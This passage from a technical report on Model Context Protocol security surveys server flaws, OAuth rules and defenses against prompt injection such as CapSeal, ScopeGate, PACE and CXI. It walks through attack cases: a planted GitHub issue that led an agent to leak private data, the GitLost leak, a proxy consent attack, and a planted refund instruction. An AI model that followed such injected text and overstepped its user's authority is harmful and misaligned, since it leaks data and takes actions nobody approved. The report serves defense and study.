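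Padilla's 91.8% is the share of servers without OAuth, a standard for granting software limited access to an account, but some of those servers required another kind of credential. In one scan in July 2026, 106 of 464 servers (23%) offered tools without requiring any credential. Padilla's audit also left out servers that rejected its first requests, so it probably overstates the share of live servers that lack OAuth.

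#### Suspected and confirmed flaws

Automated scanners raise many false alarms. Kraishan checked 294 findings by hand and judged 56% of them correct. The rate was 93% for software dependencies with no fixed version but only 17% for command injection, in which a server passes a caller's text to a shell. Correcting for these errors cut the estimated share of servers with command injection from 1.06% to 0.18%.

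Language models made more false reports. TrendAI's *Hunt Them All* describes the audit of more than 19,000 projects behind the company's figures. One model reported 17,558 vulnerabilities, and a second pass reduced them to just over 15,000. TrendAI had another model check a random sample of 2,287, which left 438. Human reviewers confirmed 93 of those as exploitable. They rejected many of the others because the model had ignored the context, for instance by reporting that a caller could write to a database when the tool already allowed that.

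The 93 cases are 4.1% of the sample, and TrendAI used that rate to estimate that 3.1% to 8.6% of all projects are exploitable. But the rate is a share of suspected flaws, not of projects, and a single project can have several suspected flaws or none. Applying it to the 15,000 suspected flaws gives about 600 real ones in an unknown number of projects. The true number could be higher because nobody checked the 1,849 cases that the last model rejected. *Stars Don't Save You* describes the flaws in its 2,259 projects as confirmed, but it draws on the same audit, so they are better understood as suspected.

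#### Live servers

Reviewing source code can turn up flaws that nobody can reach and miss configuration mistakes on running servers. Padilla's live tests avoid both problems, but they cover only servers on the internet. They also simulate a stranger who calls the server directly, without an agent. An approval gate in the user's host would not stop that stranger, because the calls never pass through the host.

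Padilla personally verified all 68 flaws and reported them to the servers' maintainers. In three of the published cases, the server had failed to check its input. A search tool let callers alter its database query, a web-fetching tool could reach a cloud provider's internal service, and a third tool inserted callers' text into a model's instructions. A server could have more than one flaw, so the 68 flaws affect at most 16% of the servers audited. Padilla worked alone and has not yet measured the testing software's accuracy.

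The survey also found 687 tools for running shell commands that had no access control. The count covers 640 servers, including 226 that Padilla did not fully audit, and one server may have many of these tools. Padilla identified them mainly from their names, descriptions and parameters, so some may run in isolated containers where they can do little harm. But an attacker who reaches a working one does not need to find a flaw, because the tool is designed to run commands.

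#### Hobby projects and popular servers

Many of the servers in these surveys have few users. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classified more than half of the projects in six MCP marketplaces as low-value or abandoned. The median server in Kraishan's census had one GitHub star. Of the servers Padilla confirmed were live on one day in July, 41.6% were gone three days later. None of the surveys weighted its rate by the number of installations, so an abandoned server counts as much as one with thousands of users.

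Popularity is only a weak sign of safety. TrendAI found that the average number of problems per server barely changed with its star count or whether a directory had marked it as verified. In Kraishan's data, 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers had a serious finding, compared with 18.6% of the second-least popular tenth, but there was no steady trend in between. A known publisher may be a better sign. Hasan and colleagues' general scanner found nothing in the 61 servers that organizations maintained for their own products, though that is a small group.

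### Poisoned descriptions in public code

The surveys found little tool poisoning in public code, although the attack works well in demonstrations. Most of the 18 suspicious descriptions that Li and Gao found belonged to projects built to demonstrate it. Five others contained instructions for the model to call another tool, apparently because their developers didn't realize that the host might run a different tool with the same name. Kraishan's scanner found no poisoning.

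That zero is weaker evidence than it seems. Kraishan reports it for 14,353 servers, which would put the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval at 0.03%. But the scanner extracted tool definitions from only 4,238 projects, which raises the limit to about 0.09%. It also searched for known wording patterns, which an attacker could avoid. A publisher planning a rug pull would keep the public description clean until people had installed the server.

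Even if few servers are poisoned, a single popular one could harm many people. For most users, though, the surveys suggest that careless code and open network access are more common problems than malicious descriptions.

### The command that starts a local server

Hosts start local MCP servers by running the configured command with the user's authority. In April 2026, the security company OX Security called this a design flaw in MCP. Others hold that running a program the user has chosen is the intended behavior.

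One reason to call it a flaw is that the command can name any program. The host has to run the command to find out whether it starts an MCP server, so a harmful command takes effect even if the connection then fails. The command also often comes from someone other than the user, such as whoever wrote an example on a registry page. An agent that could edit its host's configuration might add a command that starts a program outside the sandbox.

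Safeguards added to MCP's official software libraries would also reach most applications at once, which would be faster and more reliable than leaving each developer to add them. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 GitHub projects that connect to MCP servers and found that 81.1% of those that could be classified used an official library to do so.

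The opposing argument is that a local server is a program that something has to start, and that package managers and code editors also run commands their users choose. Anyone who can edit a user's configuration can often run programs as that user already, so controlling the launch command gives them no new access. On this view, the fault lies with applications that accept commands from strangers, such as a website that lets visitors configure a server and then runs it on the website operator's machine. A list of permitted commands would help little, because many servers need a programming-language interpreter, which can run almost anything.

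Hardy's analysis of the compiler helps to separate commands written by the user from commands written by a stranger. A user who writes the command supplies both the name of the program and the authority to run it, so the host is not a confused deputy. If a stranger writes it, the host becomes one, because it uses its own authority for someone who has none. The host can't tell from the text of a command who wrote it. It can show the user the full command and ask for approval before running it for the first time or after any change, and it can start the server in a sandbox to limit the damage from a mistake.

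Checking these commands from outside the host is also difficult. Majeed and colleagues found that 85.2% of applications keep their list of servers in a file, but only 30.7% of those applications use the most common file name. A security tool therefore cannot rely on a standard file name to find out which servers an application will start.

### How often hosts ask for approval

Majeed and colleagues report that MCP does not specify how a host should get a person's approval before it calls a tool, so each developer decides how. They used a language model to classify the controls in each application's code, and its labels matched manual checks at least 96% of the time overall.

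| Control | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| Records MCP activity in a log | 90.8% |
| Lets the user enable or disable servers or tools | 77.2% |
| Waits for the user's approval before running a tool | 37.2% |
| Has neither of the last two controls | 20.0% |

In the last group, nothing in the application stops the model from calling any tool on any connected server, though a log may show afterwards what happened. The most common arrangement, found in 40.0% of applications, had a log and a way to disable tools but no approval step. Users of these applications can turn off individual tools, but the model could still misuse any that remain enabled.

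These figures are for projects, not users. About 31% of the applications were developer tools or infrastructure, some of which may leave approval to another program. The study recorded whether the code contained an approval step, which doesn't show how many people leave it on.

The most widely used hosts may do better. All four that Li and Gao tested required user approval before each tool call by default. However, each also had a mode that ran tools automatically, and users may choose it if they tire of approving calls.

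How well an approval step works also depends on what the host displays. In the shadowing test, a careful user could have caught the misdirected email by reading the recipient's address. But by default, three of the four hosts hid the arguments and results of tool calls behind a short summary, so the user saw only that the email had been sent.

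## How MCP servers handle credentials

Many MCP servers act on accounts at other services, such as email or code hosting. To do so they need a credential, a secret such as a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof of the right to use an account. A server or agent that holds one person's credential while taking in text from other people can be tricked into misusing it, as Hardy's compiler was tricked into misusing its permission to write files.

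MCP's rules for credentials are in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the revision dated 28 July 2026. That revision was still current in September, according to WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026). The rules apply only to servers that a host reaches over HTTP. A local server that exchanges messages directly with its host should take its credentials from its environment instead, so the protections described below mostly do not cover it.

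### How OAuth works

MCP's rules build on OAuth, which lets a user grant access without revealing a password. OAuth has four roles. The user owns the account. The client, here the MCP host, is the software that requests access. The resource server, here the MCP server, holds the data or tools. The authorization server signs the user in, asks for consent and issues access tokens.

An access token is a string that the client sends with every request. The token's scope is the set of actions it permits, such as reading files, and its audience is the server where it is valid.

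Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, follows a desktop assistant that has to fetch a document from a company's file store for the first time:

1. The assistant sends its request without a token. The file store refuses, and its reply points to a document about itself. The reply should also state the scope that the request needs.
2. The assistant reads the document to learn which authorization server the file store trusts, and then looks up that server's details.
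3. The assistant identifies itself to the authorization server, for example with the web address of a document that describes it.
4. The assistant opens the user's browser at the authorization server. Its request names the file store and the scope, and includes a hash, or fingerprint, of a new secret.
5. The user signs in and consents. The authorization server then sends the browser back to the assistant with a code.
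6. The assistant exchanges the code for a token and reveals the secret to prove that it made the original request. Someone who had intercepted the code could not do this.
7. The assistant repeats its first request with the token. The file store checks that the token is valid, is meant for the file store and covers the request.

Like a password capability, this token works for anyone who copies it, until it expires. But its scope usually covers one kind of action across a whole account, so the assistant still has to name the document it wants in an ordinary argument. The name and the authority are therefore passed separately, as they were at Tymshare.

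### Audience and scope

A token's audience matters because several servers may trust the same authorization server. Suppose a company's file store and lunch-menu server both do. If tokens had no audience, a malicious menu server could use the token an assistant sent it to read the user's files. If the token were marked for the menu server, the file store would reject it.

This protection depends on three programs. The client must name the intended server whenever it requests a token, using a standard field called a resource indicator. The authorization server must then bind the token to that server, and the MCP server must reject any token meant for another. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that resource indicators bind tokens only if the authorization server supports them. Otherwise, the MCP server needs another way to confirm that a token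 was meant for it.

Narrow scopes limit the damage from a stolen or misused token. A client should request only the scopes that the server named when it refused the client's first request. If the client later attempts something its token doesn't cover, the server should refuse and name the missing scope. The client can then request a token that also includes that scope, a process called step-up authorization.

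A client can still end up with more authority than its task needs. If the server doesn't name a scope, the client requests every scope the server lists. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* defends this on the grounds that a general-purpose client can't judge which scopes it needs, while the user can decide on the consent page. But the approval rates described earlier suggest that many users will accept whatever the page lists.

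Step-up authorization adds scopes but does not remove them. When a client requests a wider token, it includes the scopes it requested before so that it keeps them. An assistant that needed permission to delete one file in the morning may therefore still have that permission in the afternoon, when it only needs to read.

### Consent given to a proxy

*Security Best Practices* uses "confused deputy" for a flaw in proxy servers, meaning MCP servers that connect agents to another company's service, such as an online calendar. The calendar company may not let new clients register automatically, so the proxy registers once and uses that identity for all its users and their clients.

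When a user first connects, the calendar company asks for consent and stores a cookie in the user's browser recording that the user approved the proxy. An attacker can then register a client with the proxy, using a return address the attacker controls, and persuade the user to click a link that starts a new authorization. The calendar company's server finds the cookie and skips its consent page. The proxy completes the exchange and sends its own authorization code to the attacker's address. The attacker can exchange that code for a token and use the calendar through the proxy as the user.

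The user agreed to one client's access, but the cookie recorded consent to the proxy as a whole. The calendar company cannot tell the two clients apart because both connect using the proxy's identity.

To fix this, the proxy must get the user's consent for each client before it contacts the calendar company. Its consent page must name the client, list the access requested and show the address that will receive the code. The proxy must also store the decision under that client's identifier and send codes only to an address that exactly matches the one the client registered.

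That remedy depends on the user recognizing the client, which is difficult for programs on the user's own computer. A client can identify itself with a document on its maker's website, which proves control of the website. But a desktop program usually receives its authorization code at a local address, and the authorization server can't check which program is listening there. A malicious local program could therefore present a well-known application's document, and the consent page would show that application's name. The authorization server must display the host name of the return address and should warn the user if all the return addresses are local. Legitimate desktop programs also use local addresses, so the warning may not help users much.

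### Why servers must not forward tokens

An MCP server that needs another service to answer a request could simply forward the token it received. The MCP specification forbids this practice, called token passthrough, for several reasons:

- A person with a stolen token could use a server that forwards tokens unchecked as a relay for extracting data.
- Clients could take the same token directly to the other service, and so avoid any limits or monitoring on the MCP server.
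- The other service's logs might attribute requests to the wrong party.
- If several services accept one token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can reach the others.

To call another service, an MCP server must become an OAuth client of that service and obtain a separate token. Each token then works for only one connection, but the server holds authority of its own and has to match every caller with the right credential.

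An MCP server shared by several users can use the wrong user's credential, as a flaw in GitHub's MCP server shows. The server has an optional lockdown mode, which hides text in public repositories if the writer has no permission to change the code. To apply it, the server looks up each writer's permissions. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529*, a shared copy of the server made these lookups with the first user's token, even when the request came from someone else. It could therefore pass text that should have been hidden to another user's model, and lockdown mode stopped working for everyone if the first user's token expired. The general remedy is to make each lookup with the credential of the user who sent the request.

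GitHub's MCP server may conflict with the ban on token passthrough. In January, GitHub (2026) announced that companies could run a shared copy of the server with "OAuth token forwarding". If the server passes each caller's token to GitHub's API, as that phrase suggests, it does what the specification prohibits. The objections to passthrough are weaker here, because GitHub makes both the server and the API, and each request is still made with the user's own authority.

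Handles replaced sessions in July 2026, and a server must not accept possession of a handle as proof of who is calling. It should store each handle with the identity from the user's verified token and reject the handle if anyone else presents it.

### Changes since 2025

The changes in the table come from the lists that Model Context Protocol published for its June 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025), November 2025 and July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026) revisions.

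| Revision | Changes to authorization | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | MCP servers became OAuth resource servers, and clients had to use resource indicators | Malicious servers can't easily obtain tokens for other servers |
| November 2025 | Servers could request further scopes during use, and clients could identify themselves with a web document | First tokens can be narrower, and strangers' programs can connect without registering |
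| July 2026 | Clients had to check which authorization server had replied, if the reply named it, and keep each server's credentials separate | An attacker's authorization server can't easily obtain another server's codes |

The July 2026 check addresses mix-up attacks. A client uses many authorization servers over time, and an attacker who controls one of them may try to make the client send that server a code issued by an honest one. The secret in step 6 doesn't prevent this, because the client would send the attacker the secret along with the code. The client now records which authorization server should reply, and compares that record with the name in the reply before sending the code anywhere.

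The check works only if the honest server includes its name in the reply, which the specification recommends but does not yet require. If the name is missing and the server never announced that it would include one, the client proceeds without checking. The specification's maintainers expect to require the name in a later revision.

The July revision also deprecated automatic registration, the feature that the proxy attack exploits, but kept it for compatibility with older authorization servers. The replacement for automatic registration still requires consent for each client, because an attacker can publish a web document describing a client as easily as register a client.

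Much of the specification is optional. Servers don't have to use authorization at all, which may partly explain why Padilla found so few live servers with OAuth. Even for servers that support authorization over HTTP, following these rules is recommended ("should") rather than required ("must"). Short-lived tokens and precise scope requests are also only recommended.

### The agent as a confused deputy

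Passing all of these checks establishes that the user allowed this client to make this kind of request, but not that the user wanted this particular one. As Dissanayaka points out, OAuth records consent once, and an agent may act on it hundreds of calls later in ways the user didn't foresee.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) gave an early public demonstration. The security company connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's MCP server with a token for an account that had public and private repositories. Anyone could open an issue (a comment or bug report) in the public repository, so the team opened one containing injected instructions and then asked the agent to look at the open issues.

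The agent, running Claude 4 Opus, followed the instructions in the planted issue. It copied information from the private repositories into a pull request in the public repository. The published details included the names of private projects, the user's salary and the user's plans to move abroad.

The agent was the confused deputy in this attack, because it used the user's authority for an attacker who could only post an issue. The attack did not require a faulty server or a stolen token. The token was valid and had the right audience, and its permissions covered every call.

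An attentive user could have stopped the attack at Claude Desktop's approval prompts, though Invariant believes many users turn them off. This was a single demonstration with a 2025 model on repositories prepared for the purpose, so it is weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed. Invariant also sells software that detects such attacks.

Invariant concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing its server alone, because the danger came from how the agent combined permitted actions. Invariant suggested giving the agent access only to the repositories it needs, or allowing it to use only one repository per session. The second rule would let the agent read the public issues but not open a private repository afterwards. It would block legitimate work that spans repositories, and it would not stop an agent from sending one repository's contents out through a different tool.

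### What GitHub has changed

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for passwords, keys and other secrets. The scan would probably not have recognized a salary or a relocation plan as secret. In September, GitHub (2025) introduced OAuth with short-lived credentials as an alternative to personal access tokens, which users have to create and manage themselves. Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen token is useful, but they don't prevent an agent from misusing a valid one.

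In December, GitHub (2025) announced two changes that affect what the agent reads. The server now removes hidden text from issues and pull requests by default, although visible instructions still reach the model. The optional lockdown mode would have blocked Invariant's attack because the planted issue came from a stranger. But some agents need to read what strangers write, and GitHub says an owner may turn lockdown mode off for jobs such as sorting new issues and detecting spam.

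GitHub went further in Agentic Workflows, a product that runs agents automatically inside repositories. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a design in which the agent holds no secrets. It runs in a container, and a separate gateway holds the credentials for MCP servers. The agent can read from GitHub, but the system holds its proposed changes until it has finished. Fixed checks then limit the type and number of changes, and remove secrets and unwanted links.

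In July 2026, the security company Noma Labs disclosed GitLost, an attack that could still leak private data through Agentic Workflows. SiliconANGLE reported in *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) that an outsider needed only one issue in a public repository to obtain data from private ones. The agent posted the data in a public comment.

Press reports differ about the cause. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported the researchers' view that no change to the code could fix the flaw, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) described the workflow as misconfigured. Both accounts can be true. GitHub says that these agents can read only the current repository and public ones by default, and that an owner must set up extra authentication to add other private repositories. An owner who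 does so while letting the agent read strangers' issues recreates the conditions of Invariant's demonstration.

GitHub has also developed a filter that ranks text by who wrote it and whether a maintainer has endorsed it, then hides anything below a chosen level (GitHub Next, *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*). It works like a more adjustable lockdown mode, so it has the same difficulty with agents that need to read strangers' text.

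The system underneath the filter could address the leak. It attaches a secrecy label to data from each private repository. If the labels were enforced, an agent allowed to read labeled data would be able to write only to places with the same label, so it could not post private code in a public comment. So far, GitHub only tracks the labels, and GitHub Next states that the filter cannot prevent leaks between repositories.

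### Keeping the secret from the agent

Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe another system in which the agent never receives a secret. A broker, a trusted program on the same machine, stores the secrets and makes authenticated requests for the agent:

1. The agent opens a session, and the broker confirms with the operating system which process is calling.
2. The agent asks for a capability to do one kind of thing, such as sending a certain type of request to a certain web address.
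3. The broker checks its policy and refuses, asks for further approval or returns a handle.
4. The agent sends the handle with the contents of its request.
5. The broker checks that the handle belongs to this session, has not expired, is within its quota and covers the request. It also rejects repeats of earlier messages.
6. The broker adds the secret, makes the request and returns the answer with any credentials removed. It records the event in a log designed to reveal tampering.

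The handle is text, but it is safer than a password capability because it works only in the session that requested it. An attacker who persuades the agent to publish the handle cannot use it.

For web requests, the broker can limit each request to a set address, method and content format, though a field that accepts any text could still carry private data. For SSH, which runs commands on another machine, the broker runs the command itself. It checks the remote machine's identity and permits only commands that begin in an approved way and add a limited number of further arguments. Li's tests of approval gates showed that an approved program can still do harm through its arguments, so the rules need to be strict about those too.

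Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two systems that gave the agent its secrets directly.

| Outcome | Direct access to secrets (both systems) | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Web key revealed when a prompt asked for it | 100% | 0% |
| SSH key revealed when a prompt asked for it | 0% | 0% |
| Secret used outside its permitted scope | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless requests completed | 100% | 100% |

The result for web keys is convincing but unsurprising, since an agent can't reveal a key it never had. No system allowed unauthorized use, so that test does not show that CapSeal's scope checks made a difference. Judging from the confidence intervals, each condition had about 100 trials. All of them used fixed prompts and scripted programs, so they provide little evidence about attackers who adapt.

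CapSeal added little latency, with a median of 0.15 milliseconds for a local web request and 0.21 milliseconds for an SSH command. CapSeal's protection fails if an attacker gains administrator rights on the machine, because the attacker could then read the broker's memory.

### Harms that remain

Broad tokens, narrower tokens and brokers leave different risks. The table covers an agent that has access to the user's account on a code-hosting site and reads text from strangers.

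| Arrangement | An attacker who steals the credential can... | A misled agent can still... |
|---|---|---|
| The agent holds a broad token | use the whole account until someone revokes the token | copy private data into any public repository |
| The agent holds a token for one server and a few scopes | use those scopes on that server until the token expires | misuse the permitted actions on any repository the token covers |
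| The agent holds a token for one repository | read or change that repository, depending on the scopes | leak or damage that repository's contents |
| A broker holds the secret | do nothing with the agent's handle outside its session | make any harmful request that the broker's rules allow |

A broker keeps a credential hidden from the agent, and a narrow token limits what the agent can do with it. In GitLost, the agent leaked private code even though the product was designed to keep secrets away from agents. A token for only the public repository would have prevented that leak even if the agent had held the token itself, although holding it would have made the token easier to steal.

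Limiting a token's permissions and having a broker hold it work well together. An agent that sorts issues in a public repository needs only to read that repository and add labels. Suppose a broker holds a token with just those permissions. A stranger's issue could still trick the agent into applying the wrong labels, but the agent couldn't read private repositories or reveal the token.

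## What a tool's input schema can and cannot check

A narrow token limits which actions an agent can take, but the agent still chooses the details of each one. The first check on those details is usually the tool's input schema, a machine-readable description of the names, types and permitted forms of the tool's arguments. MCP servers use JSON Schema for this, a language for describing data in JSON, the text format of tool calls.

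### What a schema can require

Suppose a shop gives its customer-service agent a tool for making refunds. The tool takes an order number in a fixed format, an amount of at most 500 and a reason from a short list. Its schema could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order":  { "type": "string", "pattern": "^R-[0-9]{6}$" },
    "amount": { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 500 },
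    "reason": { "enum": ["damaged", "late", "unwanted"] }
  },
  "required": ["order", "amount", "reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

| Keyword | Effect in the refund tool |
|---|---|
| `type` | The order number must be text and the amount a number |
| `pattern` | The order number must be "R-" followed by six digits |
| `exclusiveMinimum`, `maximum` | The amount must be above 0 and at most 500 |
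| `enum` | The reason must be one of the three listed |
| `required` | All three arguments must be present |
| `additionalProperties` | The call may contain no other arguments |

Without the last line, a validator would accept arguments that the schema doesn't define. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends the same line for tools that take no arguments.

A server that applies this schema rejects a single refund of 5,000, a refund with no order number and an amount written in words. The order number's fixed format excludes code fragments, which prevents command injection through that argument. MCP requires servers to validate all their inputs, but some of the flaws Padilla found on live servers arose because the servers had not done so.

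The software that runs the model can also enforce a schema while the model writes, using a technique called constrained decoding. A model writes text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The software rules out every token that could not lead to a valid call, so the next token comes from those that remain. This is possible because a schema is a grammar, as Dusseault, Wright and Andrews (2026) explain in *JSON Schema*, a draft internet standard.

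Constrained decoding, which forces a model's output to match the schema, makes agents more reliable but can hide mistakes. If the schema requires a six-digit order number, a model that doesn't know the number still has to write six digits, so it may invent a plausible one. The server also has to validate each call itself, because a stranger can call it without using a model.

### Valid calls that do harm

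Suppose a customer asks the agent about a late parcel. While looking into it, the agent reads a product review in which a stranger has planted an instruction to refund the stranger's own order, R-208817. The agent proposes a refund of 480 on that order and gives "damaged" as the reason. The call matches the schema because the order number has the right format, the amount is under 500 and the reason is on the list.

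The agent could also make ten refunds of 500 each. The schema would accept every call, even though it would reject a single refund of 5,000.

A better-written schema would not fix this. The draft standard forbids validators from basing decisions on "third factors", meaning anything besides the schema and the input. Dusseault and colleagues wrote in an earlier draft that this simplicity lets a validator work quickly, without looking up outside data. A validator therefore has no access to four facts needed to decide on a refund.

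| Missing fact | What can go wrong | Where to find the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The agent refunds another customer's order | The shop's order records |
| The user's intent | The agent refunds an order the customer only asked about | The customer's request |
| The source of the value | The order number comes from a stranger's text | A provenance record kept by the agent's software |
| The history of calls | Ten valid refunds add up to 5,000 | A log or running total |

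A server could supply one of these facts by writing a separate schema for each customer that permits only that customer's orders as values. This design seems possible because MCP lets the set of tools depend on the caller's authorization. But the server would then check ownership when it builds the list, and the schema would only carry the result. History is harder to include because MCP forbids a server from changing its set of tools as a side effect of earlier requests on the same connection. That would seem to rule out lowering the maximum after each refund.

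An order number, like the handles that MCP servers issue, is only a name, so the server has to check the caller's authorization each time it receives one.

### A text field that holds a program

Customers often forget their order numbers, so suppose the developer adds an argument that lets the agent write a database query to find the order. The schema gives its type as `string`, which allows any text, including statements that change or delete records. If the server runs the query under an account that can write to the refund records, the limit of 500 offers little protection, because it applies only to the amount argument.

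MCP's documentation gives an example of such a tool, which runs queries on a cloud database and takes two plain string arguments, a region and a query. A shell tool's command string has the same weakness.

JSON Schema's other keywords add little here. A maximum length limits a query's size but not its effect. A pattern can match simple formats, but an ordinary pattern can't describe query languages, whose expressions can nest to any depth. In practice the pattern would be a crude allowlist or denylist, with gaps like those Chen and Lin measured.

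A safer tool would take an email address and a date as separate arguments and build the query itself, but the agent could then run only the queries the developer had foreseen. ShellPlan's argument specifications involve a similar trade-off for shell commands.

If the agent has to write its own queries, the server can run them under a database account that can read only the current customer's records. Another option is to authorize the query's effect. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proposes that trusted code parse the query and approve the resulting statement together with its parameters, its database role and the data it may change.

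### Three frameworks that leave authorization to the developer

Many developers build agents with a framework, a library that runs the agent loop and passes the model's calls to the tools. In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of three frameworks (LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe) to see whether each one checks the actual values in a call against a policy before running the tool (*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, 2026).

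All three limited which tools the model could use, which the audit calls capability gating. ("Capability" here means a tool on the model's menu, and not an unforgeable reference.) None of them by default authorized each call according to its values:

- **LangChain and LangGraph** find the tool by name, usually check the form of its arguments, and run it. A developer can add a step for human approval, but it is not on by default.
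- **LlamaIndex** checks that the named tool exists and runs it with the model's arguments.
- **Stripe's toolkit** restricts the agent to a fixed list of actions and to the scope of its key. Within those limits, it forwards the model's choice of customer, amount and payment.

To show the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prepared tool call that changed a simulated merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the call, and a similar demonstration worked with LlamaIndex.

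The audit is good evidence about defaults but doesn't show how many finished products are vulnerable. A framework cannot determine who owns an order, so a developer can reasonably put that check in the refund tool or the shop's own systems. Mellafe Zuvic therefore presents the findings as design gaps rather than vulnerabilities. The audit also did not cover any checks that Stripe's remote MCP server may make.

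Developers who leave out the check rely on the model to resist injected instructions. In Mellafe Zuvic's related test of 27 models, the injected text presented a harmful, unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted it in 60.3% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 18.9%.

### ScopeGate's five stages

ScopeGate, which Mellafe Zuvic built to fill this gap, is a program that sits between the model and the tools. It uses no language model and puts each call through five stages:

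1. **Scope.** The tool must appear in the operator's policy.
2. **Authorization.** Each restricted argument must have a value from an approved set, such as the merchant's verified payout accounts.
3. **Money ceiling.** For payments and refunds, the amount must be an ordinary finite number between zero and a fixed maximum.
4. **Idempotency.** Where the policy requires it, the call must come with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a payment system recognize a repeated request. The key has to come from trusted software and not from the model.
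5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a stage or causes an error.

The second stage adds the check that the schema lacked. If the approved set contains only the signed-in customer's orders, ScopeGate refuses the refund on R-208817. This protection depends on where the approved set comes from. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy derive from a model's output, even indirectly, because an injection that can alter the call could otherwise alter the policy too.

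ScopeGate's published procedure checks each amount separately and requires a key to be present, but it keeps no running total, so ten refunds of 500 with ten different keys would all pass.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 prepared attempts to get past the gate | None succeeded |
| 29 unauthorized calls from a model that saw each reason for refusal | None succeeded |
| 10 legitimate calls | ScopeGate refused none |

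These samples are small. For the 29 calls, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends to about 12%, and for the ten legitimate calls, the false refusal rate could be as high as 28%. The 48 prepared attempts are not a random sample of attacks, so a percentage would mean little, but as software tests they exposed a fault in an early version, which let an unusual numeric value past the ceiling check. Requiring a finite number in the permitted range fixed it.

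An approved set works well when the permitted values are few and stable, as with payout accounts, but it does not check how the agent arrived at a value. If the customer has two orders and asks for a refund on one, a planted instruction could make the agent refund the other, and ScopeGate would allow it.

### Authority from the user's request

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) derives the permitted values from the user's request. It makes two checks immediately before each tool call.

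PACE's authority check first turns the user's request into limits on purpose, resources, arguments and budget. It reads only the channel that carries the user's own words, so nothing the model writes can widen the limits. It then works out the proposed call's effects from hand-written descriptions of each tool and compares those effects with the limits. For example, a request to refund one order could permit a refund for that order only, with a budget that a second refund would exceed.

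For the path check, PACE keeps a provenance graph that records which source each value came from and which calls used it. If an unsafe effect is reachable from an untrusted source or from protected data, PACE looks for a way to cut the connection, but in practice it nearly always has to block the whole call.

On eight benchmarks with three models, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons with other defenses and tied for lowest in another 14. One benchmark, AgentDojo, plants instructions in the material an agent reads during banking, travel and office tasks. On that benchmark with GPT-5.6 Luna, PACE reduced the success rate of the most effective type of attack from 100% to 8.1%. The agent completed 72.1% of its tasks with PACE and 73.8% without it.

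The team also ran each part separately with a smaller model, Qwen-3.8-27B, on a subset of the tasks, and found that the cost can be much higher. AgentDyn, the second benchmark in the table, has tasks in shopping, code hosting and daily life.

| Checks in force | Successful attacks, AgentDojo | Tasks completed, AgentDojo | Tasks completed, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
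| Path check only | 0% | 13.6% | 0% |
| Authority check only | 0% | 64.6% | 36.7% |
| Complete PACE | 0% | 67.2% | 33.3% |

The path check alone made the agent nearly useless, because most tasks need some information from an untrusted source. Complete PACE restores much of the lost task completion by letting the authority check override a block. It still halved the completion rate on the AgentDyn subset, which had only 60 cases. On the full AgentDyn benchmark, the same model's completion rate fell by about three percentage points, so the size of the drop depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Li and colleagues don't report how much delay PACE adds.

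Overruling the path check also weakens the mathematical guarantees, because the proofs that PACE cuts unsafe paths apply to a stricter version in which a block from the path check always stands. The team did not test that version. PACE can also lose track of a value's provenance when the model paraphrases, translates or splits up the value, because PACE recognizes only exact copies and certain standard encodings.

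The authority check also has no basis for refusing attacks that ask for things the user has authorized. Of 629 combinations of user task and attack in AgentDojo, the attacker's action fell outside the user's authority in 375 (59.6%). A test used 30 of those 375 cases, with attacks that adapted to the defense. The attacks succeeded in 21 cases without PACE and in none with it. The test provides no evidence about the other 40% of combinations, where the attacker's action was within the user's authority.

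### Separate authority for each argument

Santos-Grueiro's design from July 2026, Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI), applies a rule separately to each argument that affects what a tool does. Text that an attacker could have written or influenced may determine the argument only through a value that trusted code has checked and released for that particular argument.

"Determine" covers influence as well as copying. If a web page leads the model to choose a certain tool, CXI treats that choice as coming from the page, even though the tool's name came from a trusted list. Rajani and colleagues found that capabilities alone do not stop this kind of attack.

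Influence inside a language model is hard to trace, so CXI controls the input the model receives when it writes each protected argument. With an open-weight model, whose internals the operator can access, the strictest form of the design has the model write one argument at a time, using only trusted text and released values. A commercial model reads the untrusted material in one call, which returns a few typed facts, and writes the arguments in separate calls that don't include that material.

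CXI also requires a single-use permission for each action, bound to that action's exact details. Ten refunds would need ten permissions, so repeating a valid call would not be enough to issue another refund.

Santos-Grueiro compared CXI with a schema on 192 constructed attack cases. When the model could write calls freely, an unauthorized action occurred in every case. Making its output fit a schema stopped it from using malicious tools, but values from the attacker's text still filled the protected arguments, and an unauthorized action occurred in every case. With CXI, no unauthorized actions occurred, and every legitimate action went through.

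In a more realistic test, an agent worked on 400 tasks in code repositories. No unauthorized action got through, and the agent safely completed 231 tasks (58%). The other 169 tasks failed. In 73 of them the software could not parse the model's output, in 61 the proposed change lacked authorization, and in 35 the change ran but did not complete the task.

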